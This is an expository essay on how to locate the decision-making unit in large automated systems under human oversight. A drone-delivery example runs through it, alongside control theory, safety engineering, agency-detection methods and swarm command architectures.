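# Where decisions are made in large machine-controlled systems under human oversight

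## What a decision-making unit is, and why it is hard to find in a large system

In a large machine-controlled system, software makes most of the moment-to-moment choices, while a few people set its goals, watch it and sometimes step in. Drone fleets and warehouses that reorder their own stock work this way. Regulators, customers and courts often want to know who, or what, made a particular decision. They are asking for the *decision-making unit*, the smallest part of the system (human, machine or both together) whose information and choice rule settle which action the system takes. When a pilot flies an aircraft by hand, the unit is usually the pilot, but it is much harder to identify in a fleet of a hundred aircraft, even for a minor incident.

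Suppose a company delivers parcels with 100 drones. Dispatch software assigns the parcels and plans the routes, and one supervisor watches the fleet on a screen. A manager wrote the operating rules, including one that requires a drone to land on the nearest clear ground if its battery falls below 20 percent. An outside vendor trained the image-recognition model that the drones use to identify clear ground. One windy afternoon, the dispatch software sends drone 47 on a longer route because other drones fill the direct corridor. Its battery drops below 20 percent. The onboard software compares the places within reach, gives a lawn a higher score than a car park, and puts a notice on the supervisor's screen with a cancel button that works for ten seconds. The supervisor is busy with another drone and doesn't cancel the landing, so drone 47 lands in somebody's garden.

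Almost any answer to "who decided to land the drone in the garden?" is defensible. The onboard software picked the garden, using camera images that no person was looking at. The dispatch software had sent the drone somewhere it could not get home from. The supervisor could have stopped the landing and didn't. The manager had decided months earlier that a drone low on power should land instead of flying on. The vendor had chosen the training images that led the software to classify a fenced lawn as clear ground.

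Part of the disagreement goes away once the question names an alternative, which separates what looked like one decision into at least three. The drone landed rather than flying on because of the battery rule, which the onboard software checked. It landed in the garden rather than the car park because of the vendor's model. It was drone 47 rather than drone 12 because of the dispatch software's routing.

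The manager is the harder case. The choice rule came from the manager, but the battery reading and the images were on the drone, and the manager had never heard of drone 47. In *Roles and Responsibilities for Operational Control*, a white paper for the standards body ASTM, Blanks, Cook and colleagues ask whether configuring a machine's behaviour ahead of time counts as exercising command. They tentatively answer that a company that specifies an emergency action in advance may have authority over it, though not in the tactical sense. That seems right. There were two decisions, each with its own unit. The manager decided what happens to a kind of drone in a kind of situation, and the onboard software, which included the stored rule, decided what happened to drone 47 that afternoon.

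### Loops, and where people stand in them

A *controller* is the part of a system that chooses actions to steer something, called the *controlled process*. It chooses them using *feedback*, which is information about the state of the process after its earlier actions. Drone 47's autopilot is a controller because it repeatedly measures height, compares the reading with a target and changes the rotor speeds. The dispatch software is also a controller, and its controlled process is the whole fleet, including the autopilots. The supervisor and the manager also act on feedback, which reaches the supervisor every minute and the manager every month. Because these control loops are nested, the question "which part is in control?" has several correct answers until someone specifies which loop they mean.

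Engineers call this arrangement *supervisory control*. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a US National Research Council workshop, traces the term to the way a boss works with staff, giving general directives and receiving summaries while the staff work out the details. In the strict sense, people set the starting conditions, adjust them now and then, and receive information from a computer that closes the loop itself, through its own sensors and effectors (the parts that act on the world). In a looser sense, the computer only turns the operator's commands into detailed actions, without feedback of its own. Only a computer that closes the loop can respond to new information under a blanket authorisation, but the workshop report points out that both kinds may look the same to the supervisor.

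Sheridan and Hennessy list five jobs for the human supervisor: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from what happened. Intervening can be as simple as pressing a button, as when a lift operator in one of their examples sees a passenger coming and reopens the closing doors. In the drone company, these jobs belong to different people. The manager plans and instructs, the supervisor monitors and intervenes, and the company learns only if news of the garden passes between them.

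The human's role is usually described in one of three ways. A human is *in the loop* if the machine needs approval for each action, *on the loop* if the human can stop an action under way, and *out of the loop* if the human can do neither. *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, 2021) lists what a human on the loop typically does to intervene: make a new plan, override a decision, change the machine's permissions, or take control for a while. An older scale by Sheridan and Verplank makes finer distinctions. In the revised version on PetroWiki, the Society of Petroleum Engineers' online encyclopedia, the computer acts if the human approves at level five, acts unless the human disapproves at level six, acts and then informs the human at level seven, and does everything autonomously at level eight. Level five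 corresponds to a human in the loop and level six to a human on it. The messages at level seven may feel like oversight to the person reading them, but they arrive too late for that person to stop the action.

Each of these positions applies to particular actions, and a single system usually contains all of them. The supervisor was on the loop for drone 47's landing. If the company also requires approval for any flight over a school, the supervisor is in the loop for those flights. When two drones swerve to avoid each other, the manoeuvre is over before a notice could appear, so the supervisor is out of the loop. A company that advertises "a human on the loop" has therefore described the oversight of only some of its machines' actions.

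The term "out-of-the-loop" is also easy to misread, because *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* (Hussein and Abbass, 2018) uses it for a state of mind. People with very little to do become observers and are substantially less able to step in when the system fails. A supervisor who is on the loop by design, with a working cancel button, can still be out of the loop in this psychological sense.

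### Four stages that a machine can take over

Asking whether "the decision" is automated is also too coarse because designers can automate each part of the work to a different extent. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divide the work into four classes of function: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Drone 47's landing involved all four, and one can find a human at each.

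| Stage | What the machines did | Where a human comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Sensors read the battery level and filmed the ground | The supervisor can open the camera feed |
| Analysing it | The vendor's model labelled the lawn as clear | The vendor's staff chose the training images; the supervisor can check the label against the picture |
| Choosing | The onboard software applied the 20 percent rule and took the best-scoring place | The manager wrote the rule; the supervisor has ten seconds to cancel |
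| Acting | The autopilot flew the descent | The supervisor can take over by hand, if the company has built that in |

So the company could truthfully say that humans take part at every stage, but a listener would learn almost nothing about who decided, because one person may be choosing training images a year in advance while another may have ten seconds to act.

Analysis can settle a decision before the choosing stage, so a person who formally makes the choice can depend completely on what the machine passed along. If the vendor's model lists only one patch of clear ground within range, the choosing stage has nothing left to choose, and neither does a human who approves landings from that list.

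Specialists disagree about how far to trust the four-stage scheme. Jamieson and Skraaning accept a critic's point that such models, which are based on an account of how humans process information, may not describe what operators do in complex systems. The table is therefore a weak predictor of the supervisor's behaviour, but it is more useful as a checklist of places to look for decisions.

### Authority, the last word, causing and answering

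Much of the disagreement over drone 47 comes from treating four different things as one: having authority, having the final say, causing the outcome, and being accountable for it.

Blanks and colleagues use "authority" to mean the power to give orders or make decisions. The manager has authority over the rules. The company has also delegated some authority to the onboard software, which may land a drone without approval. A person can have authority over an event without knowing anything about it, as the manager did.

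Having the last word means being able to stop or change an action after everyone and everything else has chosen. The supervisor could do this for ten seconds, after which no human could.

Causation is a much broader criterion. The usual test is to change one thing, hold the rest fixed, and see whether the drone still ends up in the garden. With the threshold at 15 percent, it might have reached home. With other training images, it would have picked the car park, and with a direct route, it would not have needed to land at all. Pressing the cancel button would also have changed the outcome. Every candidate passes this test, and so does the wind, so causation can't pick out the decision-making unit for a single landing. Over many landings, one can at least ask how far the outcomes vary with what the humans do. This is the idea behind the *human share*, which measures how much of the variation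 in a system's outputs isn't explained by its machines.

Accountability is the obligation to answer for an action. Blanks and colleagues think that only a human or a human organisation can bear it, and that it will most plausibly stay with the company that operates the aircraft, since that company buys, configures and maintains the automation. They compare this to an airline that sends its aircraft to an outside workshop for repairs but still answers for the maintenance. They acknowledge that the comparison holds only if the company can see how the automation makes its choices and can adjust it to fit its own procedures. A vendor that delivers a sealed model leaves the company like an airline that may not inspect the repair. Blanks and colleagues leave open whether the maker or the configurer should ultimately answer. A 2024 concept note from the UK government raises the same problem for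 defence, asking how far back along the chain of development the blame goes if a fully autonomous system fails catastrophically.

American aviation law may soon give a partial answer. In August 2025 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed a rule for drones flying beyond their operator's sight, which it summarises in its *BVLOS Fact Sheet*. Companies with larger or riskier operations would need an "operations supervisor", who is responsible for overall safety, and "flight coordinators", who oversee the flights and intervene if necessary. (The FAA's operations supervisor is closest to the manager in the example, and its flight coordinator is closest to the supervisor.) Neither would need a pilot's certificate. Responsibility for training would move to the company, according to CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*, and Commercial UAV News' *The Notice of Proposed Rulemaking for Part 108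 Is Finally Here* describes the change as one from certifying individuals to holding the organisation accountable. The company would also have to report unplanned landings, including those in gardens. The owner of the garden would then know whom to complain to, but still not who made the decision. The rule is not yet final. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported on December 3, four days before the legal deadline, that it was still under federal review.

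### What growth does

When one pilot flies one drone, the same person usually has the authority, makes the final decision, causes most of what happens, and is accountable for it. As the system grows, these roles no longer all fall to one person.

The number of drones that one pilot controls is rising. Under current US rules for small drones, a pilot needs a waiver to control several at once (Stack, *UAV/UAS Commercial Operations and Authorizations*, 2026). According to AIN's *Drone Industry Faces Talent Crunch* (2026), the delivery company Flirtey had a waiver to fly up to 10 at once, out of sight and at night. The article predicts that 100 or 200 will become possible under the proposed rule, although the FAA would still judge plans to fly multiple drones case by case.

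As the number of machines grows, a supervisor has less attention for each. A supervisor who divides an hour evenly among 10 drones has six minutes for each. With 100 drones, that falls to 36 seconds, assuming no time is lost switching between them. In 1984, Sheridan and Hennessy already assumed that a supervisor of such a system cannot be aware of everything happening in it at once. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang saw the effect on a small scale. They showed screen recordings of simulated missions to 26 students who were familiar with drones. In these missions, several drones changed their behaviour and the display showed why. When events coincided, 83 percent of the students could not understand or check all of them. The figure is not an estimate for trained staff, because the participants were students and saw an early version of the display, which the researchers then simplified. However, the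 missions also involved far fewer than 100 drones.

The machines also interfere with each other. The number of pairs among n machines is n(n − 1)/2, so ten drones form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950. Most pairs never meet, but drone 47 ran low because other drones had filled the corridor. No human or machine had chosen the combination of a full corridor, a headwind and a lawn. Some outcomes in a large fleet come from interactions, and searching the parts one at a time will miss them.

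Human choices also move earlier and become more general. Hussein and Abbass note that people still have work to do as machines become more autonomous, but the work becomes monitoring and making decisions about the mission as a whole. The manager's 20 percent rule is an example. It strongly influences every low-battery landing the fleet will make, though the manager set it without knowing anything about those particular landings.

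It is not clear whether this is a loss. AIN reports that AOPA and ALPA, which represent aircraft owners and airline pilots, fear that the proposed rule would remove human intervention as a safety backstop. But Hussein and Abbass cite simulated foraging missions in which even simple autonomous swarms did better than humans who steered the robots' low-level actions. In the same experiments, humans adapted better to unstructured surroundings. If that carries over to deliveries, the company should want its supervisor free for unusual cases, such as a fenced lawn, which need the most attention per drone.

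Anyone looking for the decision-making unit in a system like this does best to follow four steps in order. The first is to draw the boundary of the system, because the vendor is a candidate only if it counts as part of the system. The second is to find the decision by naming the alternative and locating where the information and the choice rule come together. The third is to check whether the human at that point could have noticed, understood and acted in the time available. The fourth is to test the humans' influence by measuring how much their actions change the outcomes over many cases, since influence that exists on paper may go unused. The drone company, for example, could deliberately send the supervisor some bad landing choices and count how many the supervisor cancels. The same order applies to autonomous weapons, where the answer can have legal consequences.

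## Drawing the boundary of the system

The *system boundary* is the line an analyst draws between a system and its environment. The analyst has to draw it before saying which part of a delivery fleet made a decision. Drone 47 and its onboard software clearly belong to the fleet, and most people would include the supervisor, but it is less clear whether the vendor belongs.

Control theorists, safety engineers, researchers on human-machine teams and researchers on agency draw the boundary of a system in different ways. They would disagree about drone 47, partly because they built their methods for different purposes.

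### One decision-maker for each set of information

Control theorists start with a small unit, the decision-maker, which is any point that receives information and produces an action. In the notation of *Role of Externally Provided Randomness in Stochastic Teams and Zero-sum Team Games* (2021), decision-maker i observes yᵢ, has a rule γᵢ, and takes the action uᵢ = γᵢ(yᵢ). The definition doesn't require a body or a job title. Drone 47's onboard software qualifies, with the battery reading and the camera images as its y and the landing site as its u. So does the dispatch software, whose y includes the positions and orders of all 100 drones. The supervisor's y is the part of the screen's contents that the supervisor has taken in.

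Several such points with a common goal form a team. The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed the theory of teams in the mid-twentieth century, and *Dynamic Team Theory of Stochastic Differential Decision Systems* (2013) traces it to the study of management, organisations and government. Team members have no conflicting interests, so whatever goes wrong comes from differences in what they know. The pattern of those differences is usually called the *information structure*, which *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures* (Liu, You and Zhang, 2026) describes as "who knows what and when".

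Team theory gives a reason for counting several controllers as one. Suppose the dispatch software runs on two servers that receive all the data at the same moment, pursue the same goal and break ties in the same way. Either server could compute what the other is about to do, so merging them would change nothing. Real teams usually share only part of their information. *Common Information Approach for Static Team Problems with Polish Spaces* (2023) handles this by imagining a coordinator who has the shared part and solving the problem from that position. The coordinator instructs each member how to respond to whatever that member alone observes. As members share more information, less is left for them to decide separately.

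The boundary of the system depends on how quickly a decision must be made, because delay splits a team into separate decision-makers, just as secrecy does. If data from drone 47 take two seconds to reach the dispatch centre and the drone flies at 15 metres a second, the centre's information about its position is 30 metres out of date. The drone and the centre are then two decision-makers for avoiding a crane, but they can count as one for planning tomorrow's routes, where a two-second delay doesn't matter.

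A team can also settle into a poor arrangement that no member could improve alone. Two drones that meet head-on will miss each other if both swerve right or if both swerve left. If the left side is close to a building, swerving left is the worse convention, but a drone that switches alone causes a collision. Testing each controller separately would reveal no fault in either.

### Witsenhausen's counterexample

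In 1968 the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen used a problem with only two controllers to show how much the information structure matters. The controllers have to bring a random number to zero. The number is drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 5 in the classic case. The first controller observes the number exactly, but shifting it incurs a penalty of 0.04 times the square of the shift. The second can then shift the result without penalty, but observes it only through noise with a standard deviation of 1. The square of whatever distance from zero remains is added to the penalty.

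If the second controller also had the first one's observation, the first would do nothing, the second would cancel the number exactly, and the cost would be zero. Zhu and Başar (2026) prove in *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling* that the same holds for a chain of any length when every controller inherits the earlier observations and the cost includes only effort and the final error.

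Without that inheritance, the obvious approach is for each controller to shift the number in proportion to what it observes. Two of these linear rules tie for the lowest cost, 0.96. The first controller removes about 4 percent of the number under one rule and about 96 percent under the other. Because the goal and the cost are the same in both cases, an outsider cannot use them to determine which controller removes more of the number.

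Witsenhausen found a much better rule, in which the first controller pushes every positive number to 5 and every negative number to −5. The second controller then receives a noisy reading of one of two widely separated values and almost never mistakes one for the other, so the cost falls to 0.404. *Iterative Source–Channel Coding Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (Kron, Gattami and colleagues, 2012) reduced it to 0.167 with a rule that has more steps. In both solutions, the first controller's shift moves the number and also carries information about it to the second controller.

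Researchers established exactly when such signalling helps only this autumn. Lu and Li (2026), in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, proved that proportional rules are always best if the starting number varies at most half as much as the noise. With a wider spread, they are best only when the penalty for shifting is high enough. In the classic case, by their formula, the penalty would have to be nearly a hundred times as high. Below that threshold, no formula from a very broad class of well-behaved functions gives the exact best rule for the first controller.

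A fleet can signal in the same way. Suppose the dispatch software sends eastbound drones at 60 metres and westbound drones at 80. A neighbouring drone that senses only height can tell which way drone 47 is going, although no message has passed between them. Part of the neighbour's information comes from the dispatch software's choice of heights, so an analyst who traced only the radio links would wrongly conclude that the neighbour acts on its own information.

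Real drones can signal by radio instead of through their flying, but Grover and Sahai (2010) argued in *Is Witsenhausen's counterexample a relevant toy?* that the core difficulty remains when the controllers also have a separate channel. They also found that step-like rules can beat linear ones by an arbitrarily large factor when the noise is bounded, so the result doesn't depend on the noise being normally distributed.

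Longer chains are less stable. A controller in the middle has to read its predecessor's action, then use a single action both to steer the process and to inform its successor. For three controllers, Zhu and Başar found three competing linear solutions, and which one was best changed abruptly at two levels of starting uncertainty. If real fleets behave at all like this, the best division of labour may be very different on a windy day than on a calm one.

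Drawing boundaries this way works well for showing where one decision-maker ends and another begins, and for predicting what a new data link would do, but it works badly for people. In the version theorists often use for proofs, each agent acts only once, so Liu and colleagues treat the same agent at two different times as two agents. A supervisor who makes a choice every ten seconds for eight hours would count as 2,880 decision-makers. The theory also assumes a common goal, which the company and its vendor may not have. And it takes each yᵢ as given, but what a busy supervisor has noticed is often in dispute.

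### The control structure in safety engineering

Safety engineers draw the boundary with the aim of preventing another garden landing. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, sets out her approach, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). She treats accidents as failures of control. A system can do harm even when every part works as its designers intended, because the controllers together didn't keep the process within safe limits.

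The analyst first names the losses that must not happen, such as damage to someone's property, and then the hazardous states that could lead to them, such as a drone descending onto ground that isn't clear. The analyst draws the system boundary around the parts that the designers can influence, then lists the controllers inside it from the top down. Each controller's entry records what it can command, what feedback it gets, and its *process model*, meaning its picture of the state of the thing it controls. For a person this is a belief, and for software it is stored values and estimates.

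For the fleet on that windy afternoon, the list might look like this.

| Controller | Control actions | Feedback | Process model at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | Sets the 20 percent rule; accepts the vendor's updates | Monthly reports | Drones that land early come down on open ground |
| Supervisor | Cancels a landing; takes over by hand | Notices and camera feeds | Drone 47 needs no attention |
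| Dispatch software | Assigns parcels and routes | Positions and battery levels | The longer route is within drone 47's range |
| Onboard software | Picks a site and starts the descent | Camera and battery sensor | The lawn is clear ground |

All four process models are wrong, and nothing has broken. A search for the faulty component would have found none.

The analyst then asks how each control action could cause harm. In Leveson's method there are four ways, and the supervisor's powers illustrate all of them. The supervisor may fail to cancel a bad landing, cancel a landing when the drone has no other site within reach, or cancel after the ten seconds are up. A supervisor who takes manual control may hand it back too soon or keep it too long.

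The list also shows where feedback is missing. No entry in the table gives the vendor information about the garden, and the vendor has no further role after supplying a part. If the company began to forward complaints and the vendor retrained the model in response, the vendor would become a controller with its own feedback loop and would belong in the table.

Leveson's diagrams often continue upwards through the company's management to regulators and legislators. An engineer at the drone company would stop at the company's own rules, because those are what the engineer can change, while an official at the FAA would go further up. Both choices are reasonable. The method shows who could have influenced the landing, but not how much each of them did. It also works best when commands flow downwards. Drones affect one another sideways too, and a diagram of every pair in a large fleet would be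 useless.

### People and machines as one system

Erik Hollnagel and David Woods objected to studying the operator and the machine separately. In *Joint Cognitive Systems* (2005), they treat the two as a single system and identify it by its function of keeping some process under control. To find the system's boundary, they ask whether each candidate part matters to the system's ability to stay in control, and whether the system can control that part.

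A part belongs inside the system if it matters to how the system works and the system can control it. A part that matters but is beyond the system's control belongs to the environment. Including a part that the system can control but that hardly matters is optional, and the rest can be ignored. In Hollnagel and Woods's aviation example, a pilot and an aircraft can form one joint system when the question is how to fly that aircraft. When the question is how to keep many aircraft apart, the system can also include air traffic management.

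The wind stays outside the delivery fleet under these questions, however wide the analysis. The vendor is harder to place. Its image model matters for safe landings, so the answer depends on whether the company has control over the model. If the company can demand changes to it, the vendor is inside the system. If the vendor delivers a sealed product and doesn't respond to requests, it is part of the environment. The boundary can therefore depend on a clause in a contract and move when the contract changes.

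Hasbach and Bennewitz (2020), in *A Neuro-inspired Theory of Joint Human-Swarm Interaction*, go furthest in merging human and machine. They propose treating a swarm as an extension of its operator's body, steered much as the brain modulates the nerve circuits that produce walking. In their firefighting example, sensors measure the operator's vigilance and send the reading to the robots. High vigilance combined with high heat then triggers a "get out" behaviour in part of the swarm, without any deliberate command. The theory is untested, but it shows a weakness of the joint view. The operator's state helps trigger the retreat even though the operator hasn't chosen it, so a person can be an indispensable part of the system without making the decision.

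Edwin Hutchins's *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), a study of navigation aboard a US Navy ship, raises a similar difficulty. Close to shore, sailors on the two sides of the ship sight landmarks and report the bearings. One crew member writes them down and another, the plotter, draws them as lines on a chart. The ship is where the lines cross, and the team repeats the procedure every few minutes. No member of the team works out the position alone, and the chart does some of the computing. Hutchins called this *distributed cognition*. The fact that drone 47 could not get home was distributed in the same way, since it followed from a battery level on the drone, a route at the dispatch centre and a headwind.

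On the ship Hutchins describes, many people assemble the information, but an officer orders the change of course. A decision-making unit needs both the information and a rule for choosing, and that rule can stay in one place even when the work of gathering information is distributed. Hutchins's account is well suited to tracing where the officer's knowledge came from. If the plotter's line is wrong, the order will be wrong, and interviewing the officer won't reveal why.

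Recent writing on military teams treats agency, as well as knowledge, as distributed. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, understands agency as the capacity to decide and act, and locates it in the relations between people and machines. Ways of working together fall on a spectrum, from those that leave more room for human agency to those that leave more for the machine's. Bode criticises the habit of looking for a human at the very end of the process, because the person who approves the last step may be "ornamental", while the people who prepared the data have already shaped the result. She also criticises lists of what humans and machines are each better at, since using a machine to make up for a human weakness tends to create new weaknesses, such as lapses of vigilance.

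Her criticism of end-of-process thinking fits drone 47 well, because the ten-second button was the most visible human contribution and one of the least informed. The spectrum is harder to use. Two analysts could watch the same supervisor and place the arrangement at opposite ends, and they would need a measure such as the human share to settle the disagreement. A company might also tell the owner of the garden that "the agency was distributed" to avoid taking responsibility.

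### Would the rule change if its consequences did?

A formal test can replace some of the judgement that these descriptions require. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their way of choosing if their actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets prices for profit fits this definition because it would adapt its pricing if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to block a pipe does not fit, because it would stay as it was if someone widened the pipe.

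Their own example is a mouse on slippery ice, looking for cheese. The same small graph fits drone 47:

D → X → U

D is the site the onboard software picks, either the lawn or the car park, and X is the site where the drone lands. U is 1 if the landing is harmless and 0 if it does damage. Suppose gusts are strong, so the drone reaches the chosen site with probability 0.75 and lands on the other with probability 0.25. Suppose also that exactly one site is harmless, and that it is the lawn with probability 0.9. Picking the lawn then gives a harmless landing with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and picking the car park gives 0.30.

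The consequences change if every family in the district buys a trampoline. The lawn is then the harmless site with probability only 0.1, so the two figures swap and the car park becomes the better choice. The test is whether the rule behind D changes once the candidate has had a chance to learn about the trampolines, for instance over many landings.

The onboard software fails the test. The vendor froze its image model before delivery, so it keeps picking lawns and does damage 70 percent of the time. Kenton and colleagues conclude that a thermostat also fails, because it would carry on as before if someone replaced its heater with a cooler. The thermostat together with its designers passes, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler. The image model together with the vendor's training process also passes, if the vendor learns of the damage.

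Two more experiments strengthen the result. The first cuts the link from D to X, so that the drone lands in the same place whatever the software picks. If the rule still changes when trampolines appear, something other than the consequences of the choice is causing the change. If the rule stops responding, those consequences were the reason for the earlier change, and D is a real decision. The second experiment restores that link and cuts the one from X to U, so that damage no longer depends on where the drone lands. If the vendor now also ignores changes in the wind, the landing place mattered only as a means to the goal of avoiding damage.

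The onboard software is still the decision-making unit for that afternoon's landing. The test finds where the rule is revised in light of its results, so anyone who wants the rule changed would go there.

The method also covers cases where a human can override the machine's choice. In these cases, a machine that pursues a goal will generally do better if its rule takes the overrides into account. Suppose the vendor retrains the model on landings that went ahead. The software would gradually stop picking sites that the supervisor tends to cancel. The supervisor would then influence landings even on days when nobody presses the button, and counting button presses would not capture this influence.

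The proof that the procedure finds the right agents depends on strong assumptions. The candidates must always choose the best response available to them, and the experimenter must be able to change every mechanism and make the candidates aware of the change. Supervisors under pressure don't always choose the best response. A company could run the experiments much more easily in a simulator than over a real town.

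The procedure of Kenton and colleagues also conflicts with team theory. When a human and a robot share the same goal, the procedure merges them into one agent, even if only the human knows what the goal is. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an error to be fixed. Team theory would keep the two separate because they have different information. For a fleet whose supervisor and dispatch software share the goal of punctual deliveries, team theory has the better answer, since deliveries often go wrong because one has information the other lacks.

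### Widening the line until prediction stops improving

*The information theory of individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way to look for boundaries using only records of behaviour, based on the idea that an individual carries information from its own past into its future. Krakauer and colleagues had organisms, ant colonies and viruses in mind, but their method needs only repeated measurements, so a company could try it on logs it already has instead of running expensive experiments.

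The basic quantity is mutual information, written I(X; Y), which is the number of bits of uncertainty about one thing that disappear when one learns the other. Let Sₙ be the state of the supposed system at step n, and Eₙ the state of its environment. Three quantities then describe the system:

- A* = I(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ), how well the system's present predicts its next state
- A = I(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ | Eₙ), how much the system's present adds for someone who already knows the environment
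- nC = I(Sₙ₊₁; Eₙ | Sₙ), how much the environment adds for someone who already knows the system

A high A* indicates organismal individuality, as in an animal that carries much of what it needs within itself. A high A indicates colonial individuality, as in microbes that depend on constant exchange with their surroundings. The sum of A* and nC is the total information that the system and its environment provide about the system's next state, so a high nC means that much of the explanation for that state lies outside the system's boundary.

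If the system is drone 47 alone, its position a minute from now depends partly on where it is and partly on whether the dispatch software reroutes it, so nC is high. An earlier version, *The Information Theory of Individuality* (2014), took a high nC as a sign of having picked the wrong unit. Including the dispatch software in the system makes its influence internal, so nC should fall. Adding a supervisor who steps in once a week would hardly change anything. The method would therefore draw the boundary around the machines and leave the supervisor out. That is reasonable for most of the week, but badly wrong when the supervisor needs to step in, which is the reason for having one.

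The 2014 version recommended widening the boundary until the system got no better at predicting its own future. By 2020, Krakauer and colleagues acknowledged that A and A* can never fall as the system grows, so these measures can't fix an exact boundary. For example, if a warning light at the depot goes on and off in alternate minutes, its next state is perfectly predictable, and adding it to the system raises A* by one bit although it has nothing to do with flying. *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* describes the rule more strictly, as requiring that any addition make prediction worse, but no addition can make prediction worse as measured by A or A*. Fixing the boundary therefore requires a penalty for size, which the analyst has to choose.

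### Whether boundaries are only a matter of convenience

So far, the boundary has depended on the speed of the decision, the engineer's employer, a clause in a contract and a penalty for size. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that in their method, whether something counts as a decision depends on which variables the analyst put in the model. If the analyst leaves out a real decision, the method may label one of its effects as a decision instead. A sceptic might therefore argue that "the onboard software decided" and "the vendor decided" are just two ways of describing the same events, and that each party will prefer the one that suits it.

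The best reply is that different boundaries lead to different predictions about what happens when someone intervenes. In the trampoline example, an analyst who drew the boundary around the drone expects it to keep landing on lawns, while one who included the vendor and the complaints it receives expects the drone to land on lawns until the next update and in car parks after that. A few months of landings will show which analyst was right.

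Badly drawn boundaries have already misled careful people. Kenton and colleagues discuss an earlier proposal for a recommendation system that would aim for the clicks predicted by a model of the user, so that it would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. The diagram behind the proposal left out where the user model came from, so it could not reveal a possible flaw in the design. If engineers had trained the model on past users' behaviour, as is common, shifts in people's opinions would affect its predictions and, through them, the system's recommendations. The system would then have an incentive to change users' opinions after all.

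Observation alone can't settle such cases. *Individuality from information and intervention* (Doubrovinski, 2026) studies cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change step by step according to a fixed rule. It proves that two of these systems can behave identically, and even have the same pattern of which cells depend on which, yet contain different individuals. In a simpler case, a description of two exact copies of a pattern can't tell them apart, but a disturbance to one need not reach the other. Similarly, two drones that fly in formation and send identical logs might be following one shared command or two separate programs, and disturbing one of them would help to find out which. Proofs about grids don't automatically apply to aircraft, but it seems sound to conclude that logs alone may not show where one system ends and another begins.

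The sceptic is partly right. Including the vendor doesn't help predict how drone 47 will respond to a gust in the next second, and it adds work. No single boundary serves every purpose. A sensible working rule is to choose the smallest boundary that lets one correctly predict the effects of the changes one cares about, unless the law has already fixed the boundary, as it may for a weapon system.

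Each of the three boundaries below passes that test for a different kind of change. Widening the boundary also adds new alternatives, so the decision changes along with the unit that makes it.

| Boundary | Left in the environment | Decision in question | Change whose effects it predicts | Decision-making unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone 47 and its onboard software | Dispatch, supervisor, manager, vendor, wind | The garden rather than the car park | A third landing site comes into camera view | The onboard software, with its stored rule and image model |
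| The fleet in operation: all drones, the dispatch software and the supervisor | Manager, vendor, wind | Drone 47 rather than drone 12 on the long route | A corridor closes | The dispatch software, which alone has every route |
| The company and its vendor, with everything they run | Residents, regulators, wind | Lawns rather than car parks, for every drone that runs low | Trampolines appear across the district | The vendor and its training process, if complaints reach them |

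## Finding where a swarm makes its decisions

Drawing a boundary around a group of drones doesn't show which part of the group makes the decisions, and watching the drones doesn't help much. Intel flew 1,218 drones in formation at the 2018 Winter Olympics. According to *Swarm Robotics* (2020), a study by UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, an external computer commanded every drone, and the drones themselves decided nothing. The US Air Force's Perdix drones, 103 of which flew together in a test, work out their own paths in flight. Planners who expected a flight plan for each drone had to get used to supplying a box of airspace instead. Of the two groups, only Perdix is a *swarm* in the strict sense, a group of machines that coordinate with one another and that people task as a group.

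Where a swarm makes its decisions depends on its architecture, meaning how readings and orders travel among the machines. In 2015 Paul Scharre listed four command models in War on the Rocks, and the list is still in use. A central planner can assign tasks to each machine, leaders can direct followers, the machines can vote or bid until they agree, or each machine can react to the others nearby.

### One alert through four architectures

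Suppose five drones search a hillside after a landslide, and one films a warm shape beside a fallen tree. The swarm can either alert the rescue team, which brings them up the slope, or keep searching.

With a central dispatcher, all five drones send their readings to one computer, which compares them, decides whether to issue the alert and gives each drone its next task. The dispatcher is the decision-making unit and the easiest place for a human to intervene, because it holds all the swarm's information and one person can approve or reject the alert there. Approving the dispatcher's longer-term plans is harder. *HECTOR* (2026), which covers supervising robot fleets, notes that no general measure reliably predicts whether a machine's plan will stay sound once it is under way.

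In the simplest version of a swarm with a leader, the leading drone acts on what its own camera shows and the others follow it. If the leader mistakes the warm shape for a rock, the swarm acts on that mistake even if a follower had a better view. A human can set the leader's goals or take over its controls, but can reach the followers only through the leader. The leader can also change during the flight. UNIDIR describes succession rules under which command passes to the surviving drone with the lowest tail number, or to the one flying highest. Decisions are then made on a different aircraft, selected by a rule that somebody wrote before take-off.

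In a voting swarm, each drone compares its own image with a threshold and broadcasts yes or no, and the alert goes out once there are enough yeses. Some designs have no count. Under the voter model, a drone adopts the opinion of one randomly chosen neighbour, and under the majority rule it adopts the opinion most common among its neighbours. Both repeat until the swarm agrees. The voter model is usually accurate but slow, while the majority rule is faster and makes more mistakes, according to *Evolution of Collective Decision-Making Mechanisms for Collective Perception* (2023). A human can set the threshold, cast a vote or review the result. Stepping in halfway is difficult because people can't readily see how far such a swarm has got towards agreement, as Verbruggen (2019) points out in *The Question of Swarms Control*.

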